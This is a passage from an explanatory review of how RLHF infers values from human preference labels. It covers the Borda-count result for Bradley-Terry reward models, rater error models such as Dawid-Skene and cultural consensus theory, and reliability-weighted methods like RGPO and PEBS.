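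If wants are hidden facts, evidence other than behavior might reveal them. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only four tens would beat, and she calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, based on his confident manner, that he has the four tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites but lead to the same call. Anyone who could read Alice's reasoning as a program could still tell them apart, because one version calls if her chance of winning is above 50% and the other calls if it is below.

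The theorem therefore shows only that behavior alone can't separate values from mistakes; other evidence might. Reading the program also requires knowing that the quantity labeled "chance of winning" is in fact the chance of winning, which is much harder to establish in a brain than in a computer. Armstrong later went further and argued that a person's preferences are an interpretation that observers adopt for a purpose, not a fact about the person. One can accept the proof without accepting this view, and still think it is a fact about Alice that she wants the money.

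### What assumptions buy, and what wrong ones cost

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much a wrong error model harms reward inference by simulating people with known biases, such as shortsightedness and optimism. They didn't use real participants, partly because they would have needed to know those people's true rewards, and inferring them would have required the assumptions being tested. When the learner treated a systematically biased person as only noisy, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behavior and kept its initial guess.

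In Steinhardt and Evans's procrastination example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious paper and waits until the last day. After six days, a model that allows only random mistakes assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. If the model also allows for a strong pull toward immediate comfort, that probability never gets so high.

Chan and colleagues also found that a rough error model may be enough, since knowing the type of bias but not its strength often gave much better results than treating errors as noise. With a fully correct model, biased people could even be more informative than rational ones. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whatever they valued, so their behavior removed almost none of the learner's uncertainty. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the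 road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and their behavior removed about half of that uncertainty.

Noisy raters can be informative. A perfectly consistent rater picks the better reply every time, whether the difference in reward is 0.1 or 10, so the choices don't reveal its size. A Boltzmann rater picks the worse reply more often when the difference is small, so a developer can estimate the difference from how often this happens. But this works only if the developer already knows that these choices are mistakes and what rule produces them.

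Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that when actions vary continuously, an arbitrarily small error in the model of a person can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. Their construction changes the person's behavior at exactly the actions in the dataset, a situation they consider unlikely in practice.

They also proved a more encouraging result. If the log-probability of each action is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, the expected squared error in the reward is at most 2/c times the error in the model of the person, where c measures the curvature. Roughly, the condition requires that once raising a reward has made an action less likely, raising it further never makes the action more likely. They found in experiments that many natural biases met this condition, but they also give a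 simple navigation problem that violates it. Both theorems assume that a single true reward exists and that the correct model of the person would recover it, so neither addresses the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised.

How much error is tolerable depends on what the model of human behavior gets wrong. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out precisely how far behavior can depart from three standard models, including the Boltzmann rule, before inferences about reward become faulty. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that a wide class of models cannot tolerate errors about how much people discount the future or what their actions lead to. These errors should matter less for comparisons of finished replies than for long tasks.

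In long tasks, an observer can also mistake future benefits for immediate ones. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that setting each action's reward to the logarithm of its probability fits any behavior perfectly. For a single choice between the headache replies, this gives a gap of 0.85, the same as the Boltzmann estimate with β = 1. Over a sequence of choices, it makes a student who revises every evening for an exam seem to enjoy revising. Canceling the exam and watching what the student does could help, but the observer must still assume something about how the student plans, because an unrestricted model of planning can fit the student's behavior with and without the exam.

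People may also still be learning what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied an observer who watches such a person choose. They first assumed only that the person's average shortfall from the best option shrinks toward zero. The observer can then learn which option is best, but can't reliably learn how the person values the others. The person in the proof always makes the same choice, much like the rater who always picks the confident reply, and might value only the chosen option or value all options equally.

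The observer gets a stronger guarantee by also assuming that the person follows the Boltzmann rule with a known β, using estimates of each option's value that improve over time. The observer can then count how often the person picks each option and convert the shares into rewards. If the person learns fast enough, the observer's average error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of choices, so a hundred times as many choices cut it about tenfold. Early choices that conflict with the later estimates count as mistakes. The assumption that estimates improve seems reasonable for someone choosing films, who finds out whether each one was any good, but less so for raters who compare medical advice, since they rarely learn how the patient fared.

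People may misjudge the outcomes they learn from. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a user who sometimes misperceives whether an option worked. Suppose two options succeed 20% and 60% of the time, and the user mistakes half of all failures for successes. This user will behave exactly like one who perceives outcomes accurately and whose options succeed 60% and 80% of the time. Someone who sees only the choices cannot tell the two users apart, however long they watch.

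Biechy and colleagues prove that intervention can work for confirmation bias, in which people discount an option's failures more when they trust it more. The observer makes a trusted option fail several times in a row. An accurate user abandons it, while a sufficiently confident biased user keeps choosing it. The test requires an assistant to deliberately fail its user, and it can miss biases that don't depend on the user's prior beliefs. It also relies on success and failure being objective, which gives the designers a standard for judging the user's perceptions before they begin.

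### Is agreement about irrationality a kind of approval?

People constantly judge which of each other's actions are mistakes, and they often agree. For example, almost nobody thinks people truly value paying prices close to a random number they have just heard. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions they did not learn from observation, and hope that developers can find a small set of them. *"Normative assumptions" need not be complex* argues that these assumptions could be much simpler than the values they help to identify. If a system already understands human concepts, telling it to treat a body of psychology research as roughly true might be enough.

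But the judgment that anchoring is a bias is also something people say, so it is one more row in Christiano's table. *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives* concedes that a labeled database of lies and half-truths is "just asking humans again, at a meta level". The developer adds the decision to give these rows priority over others. On this view, people who agree that certain choices are irrational are approving of disregarding those choices, perhaps including their own. A label can then be an error by a standard that goes beyond recorded approval but still rests on approval.

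Agreement is sometimes evidence of an independent fact. People agree that 7 × 8 is 56, and their agreement is not what makes it true. But arithmetic has proofs that anyone can check, and it is less clear what would play that role for anchoring. Armstrong's own explanation is that a theory of rationality is mainly a theory of what shouldn't matter. He calls it a bias when buyers offer more after hearing a high random number, and perfectly rational when they offer more after a compliment from the seller that they know will be broadcast to the world. He places offering more after a compliment without the broadcast somewhere in between.

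Preferring a confident tone also falls somewhere between a value and a mistake. The tone is little evidence of whether a headache is dangerous, but a frightened patient may have good reason to want reassurance. People are least likely to agree on what counts as a mistake in cases like this, where a developer most needs them to. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky of the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choices between gambles. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. That change does not establish whether they had corrected a mistake or made one.

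## Pooling raters who want different things

Inferring one person's values from their labels is hard, and developers rarely try. They usually pool labels from many people and fit a single set of scores to all of them, as if one rater had given every label. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call this rater a "mythical" user. The mythical user is a fair summary of the raters when they want the same thing and their labels differ only because of random mistakes. When raters want different things, the fitted scores still give one ranking, which must combine their preferences by some rule, even if nobody chose that rule.

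Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out that rule. They start from hidden context, which is anything that affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input. The rater's identity is the obvious case, because developers usually pool labels anonymously. Other cases are the instructions a rater was following and the random lapses that ordinary noise models describe. Hidden context therefore includes both mistakes and differences in values. Both produce labels that no single set of scores can match, and the reward model cannot distinguish them.

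### The Borda theorem

The theorem is that a Bradley–Terry fit to such labels ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule. A reply's Borda count here is the share of raters who prefer it to another reply, averaged over all the other replies. The proof assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any reply any score.

The idea of the proof is short. Training adjusts the scores until no small change improves the fit. For the Bradley–Terry formula, that happens when, for every reply x,

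sum over y of predicted P(x over y) = sum over y of actual P(x over y)

The fitted model must match each reply's total wins, but not the result of any particular pair. A reply's predicted total rises with its score, and every reply is compared with the same set of replies (counting a reply as tied with itself), so a reply with more actual wins must have a higher score.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the equation to a 1929 paper on tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, and credit a 2009 paper with the theorem in nearly its present form. Siththaranjan and colleagues brought it to RLHF. The theorem also holds if developers draw both replies independently from the same pool, even when some pairs are more likely than others, with each opposing reply weighted by how often it comes up.

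### A ranking that nobody gave

Suppose the headache example has a third reply, C, which is a long message that lists every possible cause and urges an appointment. Suppose also that 55% of a large group of raters want brevity and rank A > B > C, while 45% want caution and rank B > C > A. All of them report their preferences without error.

| Pair | Raters who pick the first reply | Prediction of the fitted model |
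|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 37% |
| A over C | 55% | 73% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

A wins a majority against each of the others, but its average win rate is only 55%. B's is 72.5%, because B gets 45% of the votes against A and all of them against C. C's is 22.5%. The fit therefore ranks B above A and gives the majority's choice of A over B a probability below one half. The model's predictions for all three pairs are wrong, but they match the actual average win rates. For example, it gives B 63% against A and 82% against C, which average to 72.5%.

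It is hard to say whose standard the fitted order, B > A > C, represents. No rater ranks the replies that way, and the majority order is A > B > C. If departures from the fitted order are errors, every rater is wrong in one in three comparisons: the first group when they choose A over B, and the second when they choose C over A. The fitted order also doesn't minimize errors, since it contradicts 33% of the labels and the majority order would contradict 30%.

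The Boltzmann rule guarantees that, with enough labels, the majority is right about any one pair. These raters don't follow the rule, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

The standard is still built entirely from what raters marked, so it is a form of group approval. But the raters supplied only the comparisons, and the rule for combining them came with a formula that developers adopted for statistical convenience.

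Whether A or B comes first also depends on facts that have little to do with either. If the cautious raters moved C to the bottom of their ranking but still preferred B to A, A's average would rise to 0.775, B's would stay at 0.725, and A would come first. A would also come first if C made up less than a tenth of the replies drawn for comparison, or if the pool held nine interchangeable versions of A instead of one. Halpern and colleagues think near-copies are a serious problem for language models, which can produce many paraphrases of the same answer. One proposed fix gives a reply less weight when many others are close to it, but someone then has to specify which replies count as close.

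Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting has a larger effect. Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks replies by how many majority contests they win. In the example, A then comes first, and the votes counted as errors all come from the cautious 45%. Engineers describe this step as removing noise, but the votes in this example contain none.

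Borda count also rewards insincerity, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. If the brevity group falsely marked C above B, the average win rates would be 0.55 for A, 0.50 for C and 0.45 for B, so the group's favorite, A, would win. The group's labels would then all agree with the fitted order, so none would count as mistakes by this standard, although some of its honest labels do.

Actual reward models lack the freedom the theorem assumes, because one network has to score every reply to every prompt. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, the fitted model can rank one reply above another that every rater prefers. Later work extended this result to richer models. The fitted scores are therefore a poor standard of correctness, since the limits of the model's form can make a unanimous judgment count as an error.

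### Why not average what people want?

A natural alternative is to rank replies by average utility, or how much each reply benefits people on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on their labels makes the chatbot leave the grants out. Mentioning the grants would have higher average utility, because leaving them out spares most users a slight annoyance but deprives a minority of information they badly need.

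The two rules can differ even when the majority agrees with average utility on every pair. Suppose 60% of users value reply A at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90% value B at 3 and the rest value it at 1, and everyone values C at 2. A has the highest average, and most users prefer it to each of the others. But B has the higher Borda count, because 90% of users prefer B to C while only 60% prefer A to C.

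The difference arises because Borda count converts each person's utilities into ranks before averaging them, so a strong preference counts for little more than a slight one. That hurts the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving full weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous too.

Comparisons can't in general reveal average utility. Suppose A is worth 0 to everyone, while B is worth 3 to half the raters and −1 to the other half. B is better on average. Now change B's values to 1 and −3, and B is worse on average. The labels split 50–50 in both cases, so no method that uses only the labels can tell them apart. Numerical ratings would in principle allow averaging, but the PRISM rater scored the same greeting 10, 50 and 100, which suggests that such ratings can be unreliable.

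Gölz and colleagues calculated how far this ignorance can lower average utility. In their model, each user has utilities between 0 and 1 and follows the Boltzmann rule with the same β. If each user gives one comparison, then for any method there is some population where the best possible average utility is at least about β/2 times what the method achieves. At β = 5, a method can end up with only about 40% of the best average. The worst-case ratio is larger for standard RLHF, and it grows exponentially with β when developers add the usual penalty for straying from the starting model.

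More consistent raters make the problem worse because, as with a single rater, the size of a difference has to be inferred from inconsistency in their choices. These are worst cases, and they don't show how large the loss is in a typical dataset.

### How much real disagreement is error?

How much the theorem matters depends on why raters disagree. It matters less if most disagreement consists of slips, because Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted order generally matches average utility when hidden context adds the same kind of independent random noise to every reply.

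Zhang and colleagues sorted the causes of disagreement in their two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, into ten categories within four classes. A pair can have more than one cause, so the columns don't sum to 100%.

| Class | What raters disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague task | How to interpret the prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
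| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | One refusal or another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Made-up facts, garbled text and other faults | 14% | 24% |

By their count, factors such as length, complexity and vague prompts influence more than 75% of disagreements. The last row covers faults in the replies, which some raters miss and others notice but consider minor, so even that row is not a count of raters' mistakes.

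The categories reflect the researchers' own interpretation of the examples, and three researchers who labeled the same 50 pairs from each dataset agreed only moderately. A rater's mistake can also look like a difference in taste, as when the rater picks the short headache reply without realizing what it leaves out. The 75% figure shows that style and ambiguity are usually involved, but some raters in those cases may still have judged badly.

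Reward models are about as confident on pairs where raters disagree as on pairs where they agree. One trained on majority labels from MultiPref gave its preferred reply an average 79% chance of winning when raters agreed, 80% when they were divided, and 82% when they strongly preferred opposite replies. Training on every rater's label lowered these averages to 67%, 66% and 69%, but made the model no better at distinguishing disputed pairs from agreed ones.

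A likely reason for this is that a network trained on a few labels per pair learns which features usually win, and scores replies by those features whether or not raters agree. Borda count doesn't explain it, because with only two replies and unlimited labels, the Bradley–Terry formula would fit an even split.

Tests of chatbots can have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues examined the prompts most likely to divide people in WildBench, a benchmark that uses a language model to judge replies. Where some chatbots complied and others refused, the judge always preferred compliance. In six cases a chatbot asked what the user meant instead of guessing, and it lost in five.

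### Giving each reply a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a remedy called distributional preference learning, which gives each reply a distribution of possible scores instead of a single number. One version estimates a mean and a variance, and another spreads probability over ten score levels. Training raises the chance that a score drawn from the preferred reply's distribution is higher than one drawn from the other's. The spread is meant to represent disagreement among raters, so if they are divided, it should stay wide even with unlimited data.

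They tested this on a dataset from Anthropic in which half the labels mark the more helpful reply and half mark the less harmful one. The prompts revealed which criterion applied, so they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. They then tested the reward models on 187 prompts written to trick a chatbot into misbehaving, each paired with one safe and one unsafe reply. A standard reward model trained on the mixture scored the unsafe reply higher 25% of the time.

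When the team judged replies by their average scores, the distributional models did slightly worse, at 31% and 32%. Judging each reply by the bottom 1% of its range instead cut the rates to 20% and 13%, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary requests. This rule gives a reply's harshest critics close to a veto. That is sensible when the critics are worried about harm, but the designers chose the rule, and the labels don't support it over any other. In the headache example, it would probably favor B even more strongly, since nobody ranks B last and 45% rank A last.

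Estimating the ranges is also difficult. The two populations that both split 50–50 would still produce identical ranges, and Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open when the estimates are accurate. Zhang and colleagues tried the mean-and-variance version on their two datasets. It scored 0.55 and 0.57 at detecting contested pairs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while standard models scored 0.44 to 0.49. But it correctly predicted only 53% and 57% of raters' choices, compared with roughly 65% and 68% for the standard models. Zhang and colleagues' own version, which also learns from ties and from how strongly raters preferred a reply, matched the standard models' accuracy and scored 0.62 and 0.58 on detection.

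### In defense of Borda count

A developer who wants one ranking from people who disagree has to combine their rankings with some voting rule. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no such rule can meet all four of these conditions: it works for any set of rankings, respects unanimous preferences, has no dictator whose preferences always decide the group's, and ranks any two options using only people's views of those two. Borda count fails the last condition, which is why moving C could change the order of A and B.

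Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, argues that the last condition is too strict. One of his examples has the same structure and 55–45 split as the headache case. The 45% place C between B and A, while the 55% rank A and B next to each other, which suggests that the 45% see a larger gap between A and B. If each rater's three utilities were independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the expected gap would be 0.5 for the 45% and 0.25 for the 55%, and B would have the higher average utility. On this view, Borda count is right to overrule the majority, because the minority probably cares more.

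Maskin relaxes Arrow's condition so that, when comparing two options, a rule may also consider how many others each person ranks between them. He proves that Borda count is the only rule that meets this condition and several mild ones, such as treating all voters equally. His proof assumes a continuum of voters. *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends it to finite groups.

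The argument is weaker for chatbots than for elections because it assumes that an observer has no prior reason to treat the options differently, and a developer often has one. C may be in the pool only because the language model tends to produce long, cautious replies. If so, its place between B and A is poor evidence of how strongly anyone prefers one to the other.

Other ways of allowing for unknown intensities favor A. In the study by Gölz and colleagues, Nash learning from human feedback has the best worst-case guarantee. It looks for a way of responding that no alternative beats on average in direct comparisons. Without the penalty for departing from the starting model, it would always give reply A, because a majority prefers A to each alternative. A developer could reasonably care about what to expect when almost nothing is known about people's utilities, which is the subject of Maskin's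 argument, or about limiting the damage if those utilities are as unfavorable as possible, which the guarantee does.

Reviewers disagree about how serious these problems are. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats the known defects of Borda count as ways alignment can fail. One defect is that Borda count can pass over an option that would beat each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda count favors widely acceptable replies over divisive ones, though critics complain that this rewards blandness. For a chatbot that must give everyone the same medical advice, a reply that nobody ranks last has considerable advantages. Liu and colleagues see the main statistical problem as deciding whether to estimate an average, the view of a subgroup, or something personal to each user.

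But anyone who defends Borda count as a voting rule has to give up the claim that it finds errors. The 55% who chose A over B have not made a mistake, just as people who vote for a losing candidate have not made a mistake about who should win.

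## Weighting raters by estimated reliability

Borda count gives every rater the same influence. A developer who suspects that some raters judge better than others can give the better raters' labels more weight and still treat the losing labels as mistakes. But the developer has to identify the better raters without knowing which labels are correct.

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) addressed this problem in medicine, where people who compile a patient's record make errors and the patient's "true" response (the quotation marks are the paper's) may not be available to check against. The paper's model estimates each observer's error rates without that response, and it became one of the most influential ways of combining labels from many raters.

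### Estimating the truth and the raters together

In the Dawid–Skene model, every item has one true label that nobody observes. Every rater has a confusion matrix, a table of how often that rater gives each label for each possible true label. One dentist reading X-rays might catch 95% of decayed teeth but also flag 20% of healthy ones, while another might miss half the decayed teeth but never flag a healthy one. The model assumes that raters err independently given the true label, so one rater's mistake doesn't help predict whether another rater will make one.

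If a developer knew the true labels, scoring the raters would only take counting. If the developer knew the confusion matrices, finding the most probable true labels would only take multiplying probabilities. Dawid and Skene knew neither, so they alternated between the two. Let x_ij be the label that rater j gave item i, C_j(t, k) the probability that rater j says k when the truth is t, and π(t) the share of items whose truth is t. The first step estimates the probability that item i's true label is t:

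q_i(t) = π(t) ∏_j C_j(t, x_ij) / Σ_u π(u) ∏_j C_j(u, x_ij)

The second step rescores every rater against those probabilities:

C_j(t, k) = Σ_i q_i(t) · 1(x_ij = k) / Σ_i q_i(t)

Here 1(x_ij = k) equals 1 if rater j gave item i the label k and 0 otherwise, and the sums cover the items that rater j labeled. The new π(t) is the average of q_i(t) over all items. A common starting value for q_i(t) is the share of item i's votes that went to label t, and the two steps repeat until the estimates converge. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, a survey by Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), warns that they may converge to a local optimum, so the starting point matters.

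### Three raters against seven

With two possible answers and a single accuracy p for each rater, the first step becomes a weighted vote. If neither answer is more likely in advance, each label counts for ln(p/(1 − p)), the rater's reliability weight. Suppose the three raters who chose B, the hedged headache reply, are right 90% of the time, and the seven who chose A are right 60% of the time. Each vote for B counts for ln 9, or about 2.2, and each vote for A counts for ln 1.5, or about 0.4. The totals are about 6.6 for B and 2.8 for A. The odds that B is correct are therefore about 43 to 1, and the seven labels for A are counted as errors.

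A rater who is right half the time has a weight of zero. Below 50% accuracy, the weight is negative, so a vote for A from a rater who is right 40% of the time is evidence for B.

A developer can keep odds of 43 to 1 as a probability instead of reducing them to a single label. In a simulation, Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty*, found that training on such probabilities gave much more accurate results than training on the most probable label.

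A developer has to estimate the 90% and 60% accuracies from other pairs, where the only evidence is how often raters agree. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so raters with accuracies p₁ and p₂ agree with probability p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Two raters with 90% accuracy should agree on 82% of pairs, two with 60% accuracy on 52%, and one of each on 58%. The developer can also work backward from agreement to accuracy, because the three agreement rates among three raters give three equations for the three unknown accuracies.

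### The mirror-image solution

Those equations have two solutions, and they give opposite answers.

| | If B is correct | If A is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the three who chose B | 90% | 10% |
| Accuracy of the seven who chose A | 60% | 40% |
| How often two of the three agree | 82% | 82% |
| How often two of the seven agree | 52% | 52% |
| How often one of the three agrees with one of the seven | 58% | 58% |
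| Labels on this pair that count as errors | 7 | 3 |

The right-hand column swaps the true label of every pair in the dataset and changes each accuracy p to 1 − p. It gives every possible set of rater labels the same probability as the left-hand column, so collecting more labels cannot distinguish the two. Armstrong and Mindermann's flipped explanation, which reverses both a person's values and their way of choosing, works the same way.

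Having more than two possible labels means there are more ways to rename them. Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019) prove in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* that a developer can recover the raters' confusion matrices from their labels, but only up to a reordering of the possible labels. The proof also requires some raters who are good at recognizing each label, though the developer need not know who they are.

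Choosing a solution requires an assumption. Starting from the majority vote usually leads to the solution in which most raters do better than chance. Han and colleagues go further and build their model so that no rater can be worse than chance, because they consider such raters unrealistic in ordinary crowdsourcing. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) uses the Dawid–Skene model to combine labels from two language models. Its starting assumptions favor accurate annotators, and it adds 400 gold labels. Both probably matter a great deal, because agreement between only two annotators doesn't provide enough information to determine two confusion matrices.

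Whether it is safe to assume that raters beat chance depends on what "correct" means. The assumption is nearly trivial if the correct reply is the one raters approve of, since people seldom mark the reply they like less. But if the correct reply is the one that leaves patients healthier, the assumption is an empirical claim that could be false. Raters who all find confidence persuasive could pick the worse reply most of the time, and their estimated accuracies would be just as high.

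Reliability is harder to estimate when raters coordinate. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, study a crowd in which the reliable raters may be a minority and the rest may collude. The dishonest raters could copy the reliable raters' pattern of ratings exactly but with the items shuffled, so no one could tell from the ratings alone which group is honest. The manager running the study therefore rates some items too. An algorithm finds large groups of raters who agree with one another, then uses the manager's ratings to choose which group to trust. The number of items the manager has to rate does not grow with the size of the dataset. "Reliable" here explicitly means roughly agreeing with the manager about which items are better.

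### A minority with its own values

In the model, agreement is a sign of accuracy, but people also agree because they want the same things. Suppose seven raters want brevity, three want caution, and none of them ever makes a mistake. They compare 100 pairs of replies. On 60 pairs the briefer reply is also the more cautious one, so everyone agrees. On the other 40 the two groups disagree.

The first round starts from the majority vote, so it takes the brevity group's choice as the truth on all 100 pairs. The seven brevity raters score 100% and the three cautious raters score 60%. If the developer caps accuracy at 99% to avoid infinite weights, each brevity rater has a weight of 4.6 and each cautious rater 0.4. The cautious raters' share of the total weight falls from 30% to under 4%. The next round gives the same result, and all 120 of their dissenting labels count as errors. The model would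 also give a score of 60% to someone who knew the answer to a fifth of the pairs and guessed the rest.

Shared values can also have the opposite effect, making a minority look like experts because its members have similar tastes. The agreement rates in the table could come from three experts and seven mediocre judges. They could equally come from three people who share a taste for caution but occasionally slip, and seven people whose varied tastes happen to favor the cautious option 60% of the time.

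Independence can also fail when raters do share a goal, for example if most of them have heard the same myth about headaches. Errors also cluster on harder items. Han and colleagues fitted the Dawid–Skene model to ratings by five dentists of about 4,000 X-rays, and it predicted that the dentists would split fairly evenly on more X-rays than they did. Models that allowed X-rays to vary in difficulty fitted much better. Han and colleagues call the labels their model infers "consensus categories", which is more modest than calling them true.

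### The culturally correct answer

Anthropologists who interview people about an unfamiliar culture similarly want to find out both what the culture's beliefs are and which informants know them best. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) developed what is now known as cultural consensus theory to do this, using much the same mathematics as the Dawid–Skene model. Each informant i has a competence D_i, the probability of knowing the answer rather than guessing. On true-or-false questions, an informant is then right with probability (1 + D_i)/2, and the answer gets a weight of ln((1 + D_i)/(1 − D_i)), the same log-odds weight as before. Accuracies of 90% and 60% correspond to competences of 0.8 and 0.2.

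The theory's first assumption, which Romney and colleagues call "Common Truth", is that one cultural reality applies to everyone interviewed. The method recovers what they call "the correct cultural response", which need not be correct in any other sense. In one of their examples, 24 people in a Guatemalan town sorted 27 diseases into contagious and noncontagious, and the model classified every disease with more than 99.99% confidence. Seventeen of the 24 had called polio noncontagious, so that is almost certainly the culturally correct answer, even though polio spreads from person to person.

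They also tested the method on questions with known answers, giving 41 students 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. The competences that the model inferred from agreement alone correlated at 0.93 with the students' actual scores, and the model got 39 of the 40 answers right. It missed a question about who starred in the film *Spartacus*, because most of the students wrongly believed it was Richard Burton and the weights could not correct such a widely shared error.

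Romney and colleagues check whether informants share a common standard before accepting any answers. If everyone draws on one body of beliefs, a single factor (competence) should explain most of the pattern of agreement between informants. For contagion, the first factor explained 69% of the variation and the second 8%. The same townspeople also sorted diseases by whether they needed hot or cold remedies, a distinction that many writers had treated as a shared belief in Latin America. For this task, the first two factors explained 23% and 20%, and about half the informants had negative values on the first. The researchers concluded that these informants had no coherent set of beliefs about hot and cold remedies, and they did not produce an answer key.

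A developer could run the same check on preference labels before weighting the raters. In the example of brevity and caution, it should show a substantial second factor, because the three cautious raters always agree with one another but agree with the rest only 60% of the time. Romney and colleagues would probably not have used their model on this example, because they restrict it to shared beliefs, "not idiosyncratic preferences", and say that preference data need other kinds of models.

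### Reliability weighting in preference training

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies the Dawid–Skene model to preferences anyway, in a method called reliability-guided preference optimization (RGPO). RGPO estimates a confusion matrix for each rater over three labels: A is better, B is better, or a tie. It trains the language model to prefer the reply favored by the most probable true label, and drops pairs for which that label is a tie. A second stage gives less weight to pairs on which reliable raters disagree.

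The two stages measure reliability differently. Suppose the headache raters have reliability scores of 0.9 and 0.6. The first stage selects B with near-certainty, as before. The second stage adds up the raw scores instead of their log-odds, which gives 2.7 for B and 4.2 for A, so 61% of the weight favors A and the pair is close to an even split. Under the team's scaling, the pair would enter training with B as the better reply and a weight of 0.52, compared with 0.88 for a unanimous pair. The second stage therefore partly limits the damage if the first stage wrongly overrules the seven raters who preferred A.

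Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the datasets in which Zhang and colleagues had studied disagreement. They combined it with three existing training methods, used two language models, and measured how often the trained models beat a reference model on standard benchmarks. RGPO improved 32 of the 36 scores. With direct preference optimization on MultiPref, Llama-3-8B's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. The largest gain, also for Llama-3-8B on Arena-Hard, was from 6.1% to 26.1% with a different training method on HelpSteer2, but the model had scored 36.9% before any of this training. Removing the reliability estimates hurt results more than removing the second stage. Discarding the pairs that raters felt least sure about achieved only some of the improvement.

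These are useful gains, but they don't show that RGPO found the true preferences. The benchmarks use language models as judges, so they measure how another model rates the final chatbot's responses, not whether the raters RGPO overruled were wrong. HelpSteer2 also doesn't identify its raters, so the experiment treated all the first labels as one person's, all the second labels as another's, and so on for six positions. Training still improved, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from something other than finding reliable raters. One possible source is the removal of contested pairs, since the share of ties rose from 12% to 29% in MultiPref and from 12% to 32% in HelpSteer2.

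RGPO's standard of correctness is also unclear. Huang and colleagues assume that "a latent true preference exists" for each comparison and that it reflects a real difference in quality, but they also call it a statistical summary of diverse labels that is not meant to force a single objectively correct answer. If it is a summary, a rater with a low score is far from the summary but not necessarily inaccurate. Yet they explain differences in reliability by saying that some raters have expertise while others give noisy or even adversarial labels. Ghafouri and colleagues list the belief that combining conflicting labels recovers a "true signal" among the unexamined assumptions of RLHF. Huang and colleagues make this assumption explicit but don't really defend it.

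*RA-DPO* (2026) uses a simpler standard. It trains a model to detect sexism, using texts that six people labeled, and treats the majority's label as the right answer and the opposite label as the wrong one. Each text's reliability score depends partly on the share of annotators who chose the majority label. One version of the method includes a text twice in the training data if at least five of the six agreed, as they did for about 62% of the texts. If two annotators find a remark sexist and four don't, the model is trained to avoid the minority's answer, though in this version the text has half the influence of one with stronger agreement.

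A third method leaves each rater's own judgment as the standard. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, starts from the fact that people use rating scales differently. One person gives most replies 80 out of 100, while another gives the same replies 50. Raj keeps one reward model for everybody but converts its score r into a prediction for each rater j:

predicted rating = α_j r + β_j

The offset β_j measures how generous the rater is, and the slope α_j measures how strongly their ratings respond to differences in the score. Estimates from a handful of ratings are unreliable, so the method pulls them toward the average rater's values. The weight on a rater's own estimate is τ²/(τ² + V), where τ² measures how much raters really differ and V measures how uncertain that estimate is. If a rater's estimated offset is 20 points above average and the weight is 0.75, the method uses an offset 15 points above average.

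Raj tested this on 1,394 people from PRISM by predicting held-out ratings. The typical error fell 8.6%, from 25.5 points to 23.3, and on a dataset of harm ratings it fell 9.7%. Most of the gain on PRISM came from correcting the offsets. Predictions improved for 72% of raters and got worse for 28%. The method pulls its estimates for people with few ratings most strongly toward the average, and Raj recommends a separate check on minority raters where unusual views matter.

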